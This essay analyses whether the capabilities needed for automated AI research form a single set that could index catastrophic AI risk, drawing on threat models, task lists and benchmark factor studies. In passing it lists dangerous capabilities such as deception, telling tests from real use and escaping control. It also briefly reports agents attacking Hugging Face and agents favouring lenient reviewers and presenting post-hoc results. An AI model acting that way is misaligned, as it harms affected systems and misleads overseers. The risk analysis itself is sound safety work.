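# AI research capability as a single set for risk analysis

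## The question and the terms it rests on

AI research, short for AI research and development, is all the work that turns ideas, data and computing power into a more capable AI system. AI companies now give a growing share of that work to AI systems, and several intend to hand over all of it. According to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the means to pace this automation. The letter is based on the beliefs that full automation is close and that it would pose serious risks.

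Some analysts go further and think that anyone tracking catastrophic risk from AI should watch, above all, how close AI systems are to doing AI research without people. On this view, weapons design, hacking and mass manipulation matter mostly as capabilities that a good enough artificial researcher could add later.

"Catastrophic" has no agreed cut-off. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets the bar at tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable social and political disruption. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage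 as examples. The choice of cut-off can determine whether an event counts as catastrophic. The 2017 ransomware attack NotPetya cost about $10 billion by the estimate Karnofsky cites, which is around his lower threshold and far below the other two papers' damage figures.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It starts as a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) that together turn an input into an output. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the network predicts the next piece of text better. Grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning all help with prediction, so the model learns some of each.

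The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks, collects many attempts, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An environment is a task together with its tools and scoring rule. This method works well for programming because a program either passes its tests or fails them. It is poorly suited to choosing between research ideas because, according to *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), the outcomes that would show which ideas were good are sparse and arrive long after the ideas themselves.

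The same essay divides the history of training into phases. Developers first trained models for specific tasks. Between 2019 and 2023, they scaled up training on broad internet data, and the models improved broadly without anyone targeting particular skills. Developers now target particular skills again, using carefully chosen data and environments. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a press account of an international scientific assessment, likewise attributes a growing share of the gains to post-training, the refinement that comes after pre-training and includes reinforcement learning. A model's strengths therefore depend partly on what its developer decided to train, so its capabilities may not all rise together.

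Evaluation means testing what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test weaker models before a large training run, the new model at intervals during the run, the finished model before release, and the released model again after any update that could add risk. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much real research work AI has taken over.

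Release makes the model available to outsiders. Many developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, and the developer cannot recall them. The developer's own staff may already be using the model before either kind of release, and Shevlane and colleagues thought this internal use, notably as a coding assistant for AI researchers, could need its own safety tests.

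Much of the worry about internal use concerns agents. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The model produces an action, such as running a program or searching the web, then ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as input. The loop repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. A research agent does AI research tasks inside a developer. A successor is a model built partly or wholly by research agents.

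The AI research set is all the capabilities that an AI system, or a group of them, would need to do AI research without human researchers. Each capability in the set is a component. Fist and colleagues note that models of automation usually assume two broad categories of capability, software engineering and the "research taste" that decides which experiments are worth trying. Research judgment here means research taste plus the ability to read results correctly. Full automation is the point at which AI research would go no slower if the human researchers left.

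### From a capability to a threshold

A capability does not cause harm by itself. To assess the risk it poses, an analyst needs a threat model, which is an explicit account of how the capability could lead to a harm, including who would act and what else they would need.

Karnofsky gives the example of an amateur making a biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make one that could kill on a large scale, and very few of those would want to. If an AI model could advise someone with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money as well as a human expert could, a person who wanted to make such a weapon would no longer need to be an expert. The relevant measure for this threat model is uplift, which is how much more a person or group achieves with AI help than without it. In principle, testers could measure uplift by giving the AI model to one group of determined amateurs,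 giving a second group only search engines and textbooks, and counting the successes in each. Nobody can run that trial with a real weapon, so Karnofsky suggests harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. Testers can also concentrate on the capabilities that experts judge most relevant to the harm, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a bottleneck assessment.

A capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is a level of capability fixed in advance with a consequence attached. The developer promises to delay any model that has capability X until safeguards Y are in place. Besides a plausible story, Karnofsky requires that the possible damage be very high even after society has reacted, and that the safeguards be hard enough to need preparation, since developers can add easy ones at once. The wording must be exact enough to guide a test, and the capability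 should be one that might arrive fairly soon. AI developers have published similar thresholds.

Crossing a threshold does not by itself cause harm. Someone or something must also be inclined to cause it (disposition) and have the chance to do so (opportunity), which depends on things like access, tools, money and a weak defence. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* separates capability from disposition with two examples. An obedient model may help a malicious user do something terrible, and a model may break rules merely in an attempt to be helpful. In the first example, the disposition is the user's, and the model only has to comply. Capability and disposition can also combine in one system. The CSIS series gives as an early instance the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

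Opportunity depends largely on factors outside the model. Tight controls on DNA synthesis, for example, could reduce the threat from amateurs without changing the AI, and Karnofsky concedes that "No AI risk is only about AI". Much analysis nevertheless begins with capability, partly because of a rule of thumb from Shevlane and colleagues, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers and users intended). They also expected tests of disposition to be the hardest to build, because a model may behave well in every setting the testers tried but badly in another. Analysts can measure capability better than the other conditions, which is a practical reason to start there but little evidence of how much of the risk capability explains.

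### A list of nine, and a proposal to organise it around one

The usual approach is to list dangerous capabilities and examine each separately. Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes published an early list with nine entries.

| Capability | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and evading detection |
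| Deception | Building false but believable accounts and keeping them consistent |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting beliefs, and getting people to do what they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | Planning how an actor gains and uses influence among many others |
| Weapons acquisition | Getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Plans with many dependent steps, revised as obstacles appear |
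| AI development | Building new AI systems, adapting existing ones, and speeding up people who build them |
| Situational awareness | Telling training, testing and real use apart |
| Self-proliferation | Escaping control, earning money, buying computing power and running other AI systems |

They called the list incomplete and expected the worst scenarios to combine several entries. A model need not have every capability itself, since a user, hired workers or other AI systems could supply the missing ones. The table's entry for AI development includes building AI systems "with dangerous capabilities", so it is the only entry that could, at least in theory, produce the others.

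Lists of capabilities or risks remain the norm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines dangerous capabilities with a list of eight items, including AI development. According to CSET's summary, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. AI research is not among them.

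Karnofsky also lists six tripwires, but he gives particular reasons for caring about the one on AI research. When he wrote, the top research teams had perhaps a few hundred people each. An AI model that could stand in for them might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers, and the resulting jump in progress could bring many other dangers. AI research may also be where automated science appears first, because developers train for it and experiments give quick feedback, and success there would be a sign of general problem-solving ability. He thinks the last two reasons could justify giving it priority in testing even without the jump in progress, though he keeps the other five tripwires.

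A working note from Forethought, a research organisation, states the rival proposal most plainly. It calls the ability to do AI research "the most worrying capability" because full automation would probably make progress extremely fast. On this account, that speed would take the world from systems that are easy to control to superintelligence that may not be, leave little time to respond to new technologies, and turn a small lead into a decisive one. The note therefore proposes giving an international project a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design. But it adds a further category for AI that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens, so even this proposal does not rely entirely on the single capability.

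Others would use AI research as a measuring scale. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* grades systems, for discussions of misalignment, by a labour multiplier: a "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company, for making more powerful AI, as having its employees run three times faster. This is different from acceleration, the present rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. Better software accounts for only part of progress, and faster workers still wait for computers. The essay's rough calculation takes two-fifths of progress to come from software and removes a quarter of the added speed for computing bottlenecks:

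2/5 × (2 × 0.75 + 1) + 3/5 = 1.6

So tripling the labour would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6, though the inputs to this estimate are guesses. According to the essay, the scale is also less helpful once AI has made human researchers obsolete.

### Unity, centrality and indexing

The proposal to organise risk analysis around AI research bundles together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

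Unity is the claim that the components advance together as one set. They can be at different levels, but the gaps between them must stay small or close soon after they open. If unity holds, progress in writing training code is good evidence of progress in choosing experiments. A gap that lasted through several generations of models would be strong evidence against unity.

Centrality combines two claims, and people who assert one often drift into asserting the other. The sufficiency claim is that having the set is enough for catastrophic capability. Its main support is the bootstrapping argument that a system able to do AI research can obtain every other dangerous capability by building better AI. The necessity claim is that little catastrophic risk exists without the set. A fully capable artificial researcher that could not get from better AI to, say, a working weapon would count against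 sufficiency but not necessity. A narrow biology model that let amateurs start a pandemic would do the reverse.

Indexing concerns how an analyst may use the set: the risk from each kind of AI system can be read from how far the set has advanced. Write *s* for that stage of advance. Indexing then requires, for every kind of system *k*, some rule *f* that gives the risk:

risk of kind *k* ≈ *f*ₖ(*s*)

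The rule may differ between a research agent inside a company, its successor, a commercial chatbot, a downloaded copy and a specialised scientific model. But within one kind of system, the same *s* must correspond to about the same risk. Harm also requires disposition and opportunity, so these must either vary with *s* or stay roughly constant within that kind. This is a demanding condition, and neither unity nor centrality guarantees it.

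To distinguish the claims, suppose a developer trains a model, M, that writes and repairs training code better than any engineer on the staff. When given twenty possible experiments, however, M reliably picks poor ones, and it reports random variation as a discovery. If M worked alone in a data centre for a month, it would implement its ideas flawlessly, but the ideas would be worthless. The case exaggerates a pattern seen in existing models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes models that do very well on large software tasks with checkable results but are limited on many other tasks by somewhat poor judgment.

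M counts against unity for as long as the gap lasts, but not yet against centrality. A defender of centrality can say that M lacks the set and therefore poses little catastrophic risk. But if M's skill with code extends to finding flaws in the software that runs power stations, and an attack through those flaws could be catastrophic, then the necessity half of centrality fails because of what one component can do outside research.

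Indexing needs a value of *s* for M, and there is no obvious one. Scoring M by its weakest component puts it near the bottom, which is sensible if the worry is that M will build a successor unaided. But that score does not reflect the attack on the power stations, or how much faster the company might move if human researchers chose the experiments and M wrote the code, even though M lacks the set. An average would give M the same score as a model that is mediocre at everything, although the two would pose different dangers.

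Indexing could still work even if unity fails, provided that coding matures before judgment in every developer's models. Strong coding with poor judgment would then be a recognisable stage, and an analyst could learn which risks go with it. Disposition and opportunity would also have to not vary too much between models at that stage.

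## Which capabilities AI research requires

An exact definition of the AI research set must specify where the work begins and ends, how much computing power is available, and how fast the work must go. The definition of full automation already sets the speed, since it requires research to go at least as fast as it does with human researchers. A group of capabilities is then *enough* if AI systems with those capabilities could keep up that pace without human researchers. A capability is *required* if every group that is enough includes it. A capability that speeds up the work but isn't required is merely useful.

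### From a question to a training run

A developer that wants its next model to learn more from each page of text must first choose what to work on, perhaps the data, the structure of the network or the training algorithm. This choice takes research judgment, including a sense of where there is still room to improve. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and six stressed that this early planning matters enormously even though it takes little time. Failure at this stage is hard to see because every later step can go perfectly, as it does for the imaginary model M, which implements worthless ideas flawlessly.

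The next step is to design an experiment that could prove the idea wrong. This requires causal reasoning, which means working out what each hypothesis predicts and holding everything fixed except the factor being tested. If a team changes the data and the training algorithm at the same time, it can't tell from a better score which change helped.

The next step is to write the code and get it working, which requires software engineering in a large existing codebase. Much of this work is debugging. One of Owen's interviewees estimated that debugging takes about 70 per cent of coding time, counting everything after the first failure. Another worried more about programs that run without crashing but produce mathematically wrong results, because these errors are harder to notice. Unreliable coding also affects later stages, because when an agent reports that a new method failed, its manager can't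 tell whether the method was bad or the agent made a mistake.

Large experiments run on many machines, and the machines are scarce. Somebody has to divide the computing power between projects, spread each job across the machines, monitor the jobs and restart any that fail. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring a large training run can depend on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. Little of this knowledge appears in research papers, as one of Owen's interviewees pointed out, so a model may not have learned it from its training data. Without this component, jobs fail overnight, or a faulty run occupies machines for days before anybody notices.

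Interpreting results takes statistical care and a willingness to doubt favourable ones. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both of the agents' manuscripts, and one thought the results clearly came from choices made after the fact. The agents had trouble deciding which hypothesis was worth a week of computing and recognising when an approach was no longer worth pursuing. When automated reviewing tools disagreed about a draft, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own answers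 to the same questions, but the pattern is a good example of missing research judgment.

After a promising small experiment comes the decision about what to scale up. Developers fit formulas called scaling laws to small runs and use them to predict large ones. Suppose that two training recipes have these error rates when given *C* units of computing power (the numbers are invented):

recipe A: 10 × *C*^(−0.10)  recipe B: 12 × *C*^(−0.12)

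With 100 units, A has an error of about 6.3 and B about 6.9, so A looks better. With a million units, A's error is 2.5 and B's is 2.3. The errors are equal at roughly 9,100 units, and a team that compares only smaller runs will pick A unless it notices that B is improving faster. Real comparisons are less clear because small runs are noisy and the formula may not hold. One of Owen's interviewees described methods that had never worked on small models and now work on large ones. A bad decision at this stage can waste more computing power than all the small experiments used.

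Finally, AI research requires many workers to coordinate. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the effective workforce of each leading American developer will soon grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. Such a workforce must divide up projects, pass on context, settle competing requests for computing time and notice when two groups contradict each other. Without coordination, a hundred agents might run the same experiment, or keep building on a result that another agent withdrew yesterday. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, treats managing other AI systems as a distinct skill and points to coding products in which one agent already supervises several others.

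In practice, researchers don't follow this order neatly. When they hit a bug or a strange result, they go back to form a hypothesis about the cause and devise a small experiment to check it. Debugging therefore draws on some of the same reasoning as choosing and reading experiments, and a system that is bad at that reasoning will at some point get stuck on the bugs.

### How other lists divide the work

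Owen's interviews for the research organisation Epoch AI, published in August 2024, are an early attempt to build such a list from what researchers do. He spoke to eight participants for about an hour each. Four had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in major open-source projects, and the others worked on topics such as model architecture and interpretability. They described their daily work, predicted what AI would automate within five years, and commented on two proposed tests for AI agents, which were carrying out a well-defined experiment and fixing a difficult bug.

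Their forecasts varied a lot, though they disagreed much more about dates than about which parts of the work were hard. Two expected agents that could carry out experiments from a plain-language description, which might cover half or more of their own work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and the remaining two expected modest effects. All eight thought automation would concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and would only later reach creating hypotheses and analyzing results.

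Chan and colleagues roughly follow Owen but use four stages. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is much more detailed, with over sixty tasks in six categories. (O*NET is an American database that breaks occupations into tasks.) OpenAI has since used these categories to sort the work of its own coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The category names below come from that article.

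| Component | Owen | How easy to automate, as seen in 2024 | Chan and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | High-level planning | Harder | Producing and prioritising ideas | Choosing research directions |
| Designing an experiment | Detailed planning | Unclear | Designing experiments | Designing approaches |
| Writing and debugging code | Prototypes, performance engineering, debugging | Easier, except performance engineering (unclear) | Designing experiments | Building code and datasets |
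| Running large jobs | Organising and monitoring training | Unclear for organising, easier for monitoring | Running experiments | Running experiments |
| Reading results | Analysing results | Harder | Analysing results | Analysing results |
| Deciding what to scale up | Part of planning | No separate rating | Part of prioritising ideas | Separate tasks for decisions that need taste |
| Coordinating workers | Communication | No rating | No separate stage | Communicating findings |

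How finely a list divides the work affects whether the components seem to advance together. Chan and colleagues put writing code under "designing experiments", so a model that got much better at coding but no better at design would still seem to have advanced at that stage. The sixty-task list guards against this by splitting a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. That makes it better for testing whether the components advance together, although the paper describes its ratings of how far AI has automated each task as quite subjective.

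In October 2026, the American research institute RAND published a taxonomy of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems contribute to their own improvement. In the paper that introduces it, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Several leading developers report that AI writes most of their new code. That fits the order Owen's interviewees expected, though the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of the share of research it does. A better measure would be how much of a model's improvement comes from AI systems' ideas, but Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on that.

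### Where the work stops

All these lists mostly describe work done at a computer. The narrowest definition of AI research includes only this software work and assumes that chips, electricity and money are supplied from outside. Owen's definition is close to this one. He left out chip design, which can greatly affect AI progress but isn't part of an AI researcher's job. Under this definition, the seven components in the table are close to a full list, and a system needs no robots and very little ability to persuade people.

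A wider boundary adds data collection and chip design. Some data collection is software work, such as filtering web pages or having one model write exercises for another. But a developer may also need to license an archive, or recruit several hundred chemists to write problems and check their work, which requires negotiating and managing people. Chip design is done on computers, but it requires knowledge of physics and manufacturing, and the designers may not discover a mistake until a factory has made the chip. Forethought partly adopts this wider boundary by extending its proposed monopoly to chip design.

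The widest boundary takes in the whole chain, including factories, power stations and the money to pay for them. The set must then include robotics, or the ability to hire and direct people, to move materials and repair machines. It must also include the ability to persuade investors, win permits and run a very large business. This boundary raises the question of how much human labour to allow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers the sensible rule that autonomous self-improvement need not mean independence from human infrastructure, but that anyone who claims it must specify how much human involvement remains and where.

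How plausible the claims about the set are depends largely on which capabilities it includes. Treating them as a single set is most plausible when it covers only software work, because every component then runs on a computer and a developer can train for many of them with similar methods. If the set also includes robotics, it could remain incomplete for years after AI systems have mastered the software work.

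Sufficiency becomes easier to defend as the boundary widens. Systems that could run the entire supply chain would already have persuasion, physical reach and control of money, which are among the powers that the bootstrapping argument is meant to derive from research ability. Sufficiency is then nearly true by definition, so asserting it adds little information. With the narrow boundary, the argument must show how better software would lead to all the other powers.

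The claim that the set is necessary for catastrophe, by contrast, gets weaker as the set grows, because AI systems complete a larger set later, which leaves more time for a catastrophe that doesn't depend on it. So a defender of the single-set view can't argue for unity using a set limited to software and then for sufficiency using a set that covers the whole economy. Each argument may be good, but together they don't show that any one set is both unified and sufficient.

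The narrow boundary is the better default for an analyst who wants early warning. Software research could speed up a great deal while people still build every chip, and a measure that required robotics would show an incomplete set throughout. Physical production would still limit the pace. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects steps such as chip manufacturing to dampen self-improvement because nobody can speed them up arbitrarily.

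### Required and merely useful

A list of what human researchers do is only a first guess at what AI research requires. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarizes key findings. People need memos because they can't copy knowledge directly to each other, but AI systems may have other ways to share what they know. Similarly, a human researcher who wants more machines has to persuade a manager, whereas a group of AI systems might divide the machines by a fixed rule. Persuasion would then be useful for getting a bigger budget but not required for research within the existing one.

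Some capabilities seem required only because people currently share the work with AI. One of Owen's interviewees doubted that handing the coding over to AI would help with original research, because he thought that writing the code yourself and remembering every decision is part of how you come to understand the results. This objection would not apply to an AI system that both wrote the code and interpreted the results, since it could keep track of those decisions itself.

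Automation can also create new tasks. Chan and colleagues expect human work to shift towards checking that AI systems have designed and run their experiments correctly. If humans are no longer involved, AI systems need to do this checking. Progress might also come from methods that are nothing like human research, and Epoch AI concedes that a task list based on human work would miss such progress completely.

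Chan and colleagues count safety research as part of AI research, and a sensible developer would too. But a group of AI systems could build a more capable successor without being any good at making it safe. A set limited to the abilities required to build that successor therefore excludes safety research, so a group could have the whole set while lacking the skill its developer most needs it to have.

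### Many tools, expensive thinking and blind search

The definition refers to AI systems in the plural, partly because of an argument by Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler described AI research as a collection of tasks that separate AI services could perform, with some services helping to develop better ones. Progress could then lead to further progress without any single AI that understands the whole process or rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also holds that recursive improvement can happen through a combination of agents, people, automated evaluators and computers.

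Suppose one tool proposes experiments, another writes code, a third schedules jobs, and so on until the tools cover every task. If a human researcher reads each tool's output and decides which tool should get it next, that person is supplying the coordination, and probably some judgment as well, so the tools alone do not have the full set of capabilities. If the tools can pass work to each other and recover from errors, the collection has the set even though no single tool does. A developer that tests its models one at a time could miss this. The collection may still differ from a single capable agent in its disposition, since a tool that does one bounded job need not have any long-term aim. Two developers with equally complete sets could therefore face different risks.

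A system might also be able to do all the work but only with far more computing power than human researchers need. Three of Owen's interviewees foresaw something like this and suggested that developers might prefer to spend spare computing power on experiments and bigger models. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, all of which its human researchers use for experiments. If AI researchers need 60 units to run, they have 40 left for experiments and must learn 2.5 times as much from each one to keep up the old pace. If they can't, they can do AI research but haven't fully automated it at that company.

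By mid-August 2026, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of use were consuming more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day at the prices outside customers pay, according to Help Net Security. Over 250 working days, that comes to $1.75 million per researcher, for agents that still work under human direction. Any claim that a system has the set should therefore state the budget it assumes, because a system might have the set only in the largest data centres until it becomes cheaper to run.

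The hardest case for the definition is a system with poor research judgment that makes up for it by trying a huge number of things. Clark thinks such a system could achieve a lot. He says AI mostly advances when people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and scale again, and only occasionally needs a new idea as significant as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Intuition helps researchers pick which settings to vary, but a program can search through the settings too. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a personal web page, mentions a small example in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a loop running overnight that tried 700 experiments on his training code.

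If a good researcher's ideas work one time in ten and random ones work one time in a thousand, blind search needs a hundred times as many experiments. That may be practical when an experiment takes five minutes, but not when each one takes a month on a large part of the company's machines. Small experiments can't always replace large ones either. A search that tested recipes A and B with 100 units each would discard B, even if B works better at larger scale.

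Repeating tests can filter out much of the noise in their results. If 1,000 ideas include five good ones, and a test passes 80 per cent of the good ideas and 5 per cent of the bad ones, about 54 ideas will pass, of which only four are good. If the system tests those 54 again with fresh randomness, about three good ideas and two or three bad ones will remain, after only 54 more experiments. But repetition doesn't help if the test itself is wrong. For example, if the answers to the test questions were in the training data, a model that memorised them will pass every time. Somebody has to suspect the test, which takes the same kind of research judgment as interpreting results.

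So mass trial and error can replace much of the judgment needed to choose experiments, but very little of the judgment needed to interpret their results. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) finds a similar limit in existing automated research systems, which work best when they already have a way to represent the problem, a procedure for evaluating answers and a success criterion. Clark himself expects relatively uncreative systems to make slower progress than systems with new ideas. If the less creative systems were also slower than human researchers, they would fall short of full automation.

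But if cheap experiments and a very large budget closed that gap, either of two groups of capabilities would be enough. One would include good judgment about which experiments to run, and the other the ability to run an enormous search. Neither capability would then be required, but a system that lacked both could not do the work. An analyst who checks only whether AI systems have learned to choose good experiments could therefore miss full automation through search.

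## Whether these capabilities advance together

Some AI research skills are much easier to test than others. Coding has many benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers), while choosing a good research question has almost none. How far an analyst can rely on coding scores to judge overall research capability therefore depends on whether these skills advance together.

A model that is good at one thing is usually good at others, which supports treating these capabilities as a single set. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for benchmarks in different subjects. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a maths test nearly as well as its rank on another maths test would.

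### One number from many scores

The standard way to study this pattern comes from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest, and he proposed a single underlying factor to explain it (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

To look for a common factor in AI capabilities, a researcher makes a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescales every column to the same average and spread. The researcher then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If it explains 80 per cent of the variation, one number per model captures most of the differences between the models on those tests.

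For *K* benchmarks that all correlate with each other at *r*, the share is simple to calculate:

share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed scores on twelve benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The data covered 96 configurations, each of which is a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The average correlation among the benchmarks was 0.79, and a first component explained 79.4 per cent of the variation. That share would be about 8 per cent if the benchmarks were unrelated, and about 81 per cent with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work, but they didn't form a separate group under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

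Other studies also find one large factor, though the share of variation it explains differs widely. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70 per cent, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) at 75 per cent for 156 models. The 75 per cent figure is based on data from the same leaderboard that Zhu used, so the two results are not independent. Krakauer's figure is 90 per cent, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

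The share is much lower on tests that resemble those psychologists give to people. In *CogBattery* (2026), which covers 54 models, the first component explains 39 per cent, and the standard statistical check supports two dimensions. Krakauer points out that developers train for the well-known benchmarks. This may explain the difference, because such training would raise all those scores together even if the underlying abilities were unrelated. But the two kinds of study also used different models, so this explanation is only a guess.

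A bigger problem is that newer models beat older ones at almost everything, which produces a strong correlation between two abilities even if they have nothing else in common. Foot size and vocabulary are correlated among children for the same reason, since both increase with age. Researchers can adjust for this by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing only the part of the score that the date doesn't predict. With this adjustment, Krakauer's first component falls from 90 to 77 per cent.

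Zhu made the same adjustment with factor analysis, a related method that counts only the variation the benchmarks share. The first factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no drop. Either way, a sizeable general factor remains among models of similar age. That remaining factor is better evidence that the capabilities form a single set than the larger unadjusted figures are, even though the adjustment also removes some real progress.

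A single number still leaves out some information about capability. Zhu withheld each professional-work benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors did better than the average with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

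Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor is breaking up. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when developers began to sell models trained to reason at length. The factor may be breaking up, but the later group had only four models, too few to establish this, and Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still has one dominant factor.

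### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the best-known attempt to put general capability on one scale, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Developers stop running old benchmarks once models get nearly everything right, so models from different years have been tested on different benchmarks, and a plain average would not work. The index links the benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one.

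Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores, without using release dates or computing power. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the later GPT-5 at 150. A rise in capability from 140 to 150 might lift the expected score from 39 to 59 per cent on a benchmark with a shallow slope, and from 25 to 72 per cent on an equally difficult benchmark with a steep one.

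The index's formula assumes that capability has one dimension, so the evidence for this is how well the formula fits, not the index itself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, acknowledges that a single number does not cleanly capture what a model can do. It uses one for simplicity, and the formula still explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The capability estimates also explained 85 per cent of the variation in a separate measure, the logarithm of the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. This is some evidence for a single dimension, since long tasks require more than answering exam questions.

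A single index fits models with unusual strengths less well. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its field.

### Why correlation does not settle the timing

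Treating these capabilities as a single set requires them to reach the levels that research needs at about the same time. Even a strong common factor across benchmarks doesn't show that they do, because rescaling every benchmark to the same average discards information about how far each ability has come. If every model's judgment score were halved, the correlation between judgment and coding scores would stay the same.

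Even if the index formula fit perfectly and capability had only one dimension, two abilities could become good enough for research years apart. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year on their original scale. At that rate, if judgment good enough for research is 1.65 units harder than coding good enough for research, it arrives three years later. The two abilities would still rise together in every model during those years, so an analyst who looked only at correlations would miss the gap.

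Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks of AI research mainly cover software engineering and leave out generating and prioritising ideas. A factor extracted from tests that don't measure these abilities is weak evidence about them.

Epoch AI also publishes separate index values for maths and software engineering, but these can't be used to check directly whether the two skills improve at the same rate. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales both sets to rise at the overall pace of the general index, so parallel lines for maths and software result from the scaling.

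The separate values do show the relative strengths of one developer's models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models have been better at software than their general index would suggest. Their weakness in maths may be disappearing, since the maths values of two recent versions were within a point of their general values. Some gaps between skills therefore seem to close within a few generations while others last, and the general factor doesn't predict which gaps will close.

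### Uneven progress in 2026

The clearest rapid gains are on tasks where a computer can score the result. Anthropic gives its models a working program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. The score is the average speedup over the original program. Clark, who is a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the company's results:

| Date | Model | Average speedup |
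|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9× |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30× |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52× |

A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup. All these figures come from Anthropic. The speedups measure how fast the finished program runs, so they don't mean the newest model is eighteen times better at research than the oldest. The task also supplies the goal, the test of success, and everything else a researcher would otherwise have to decide.

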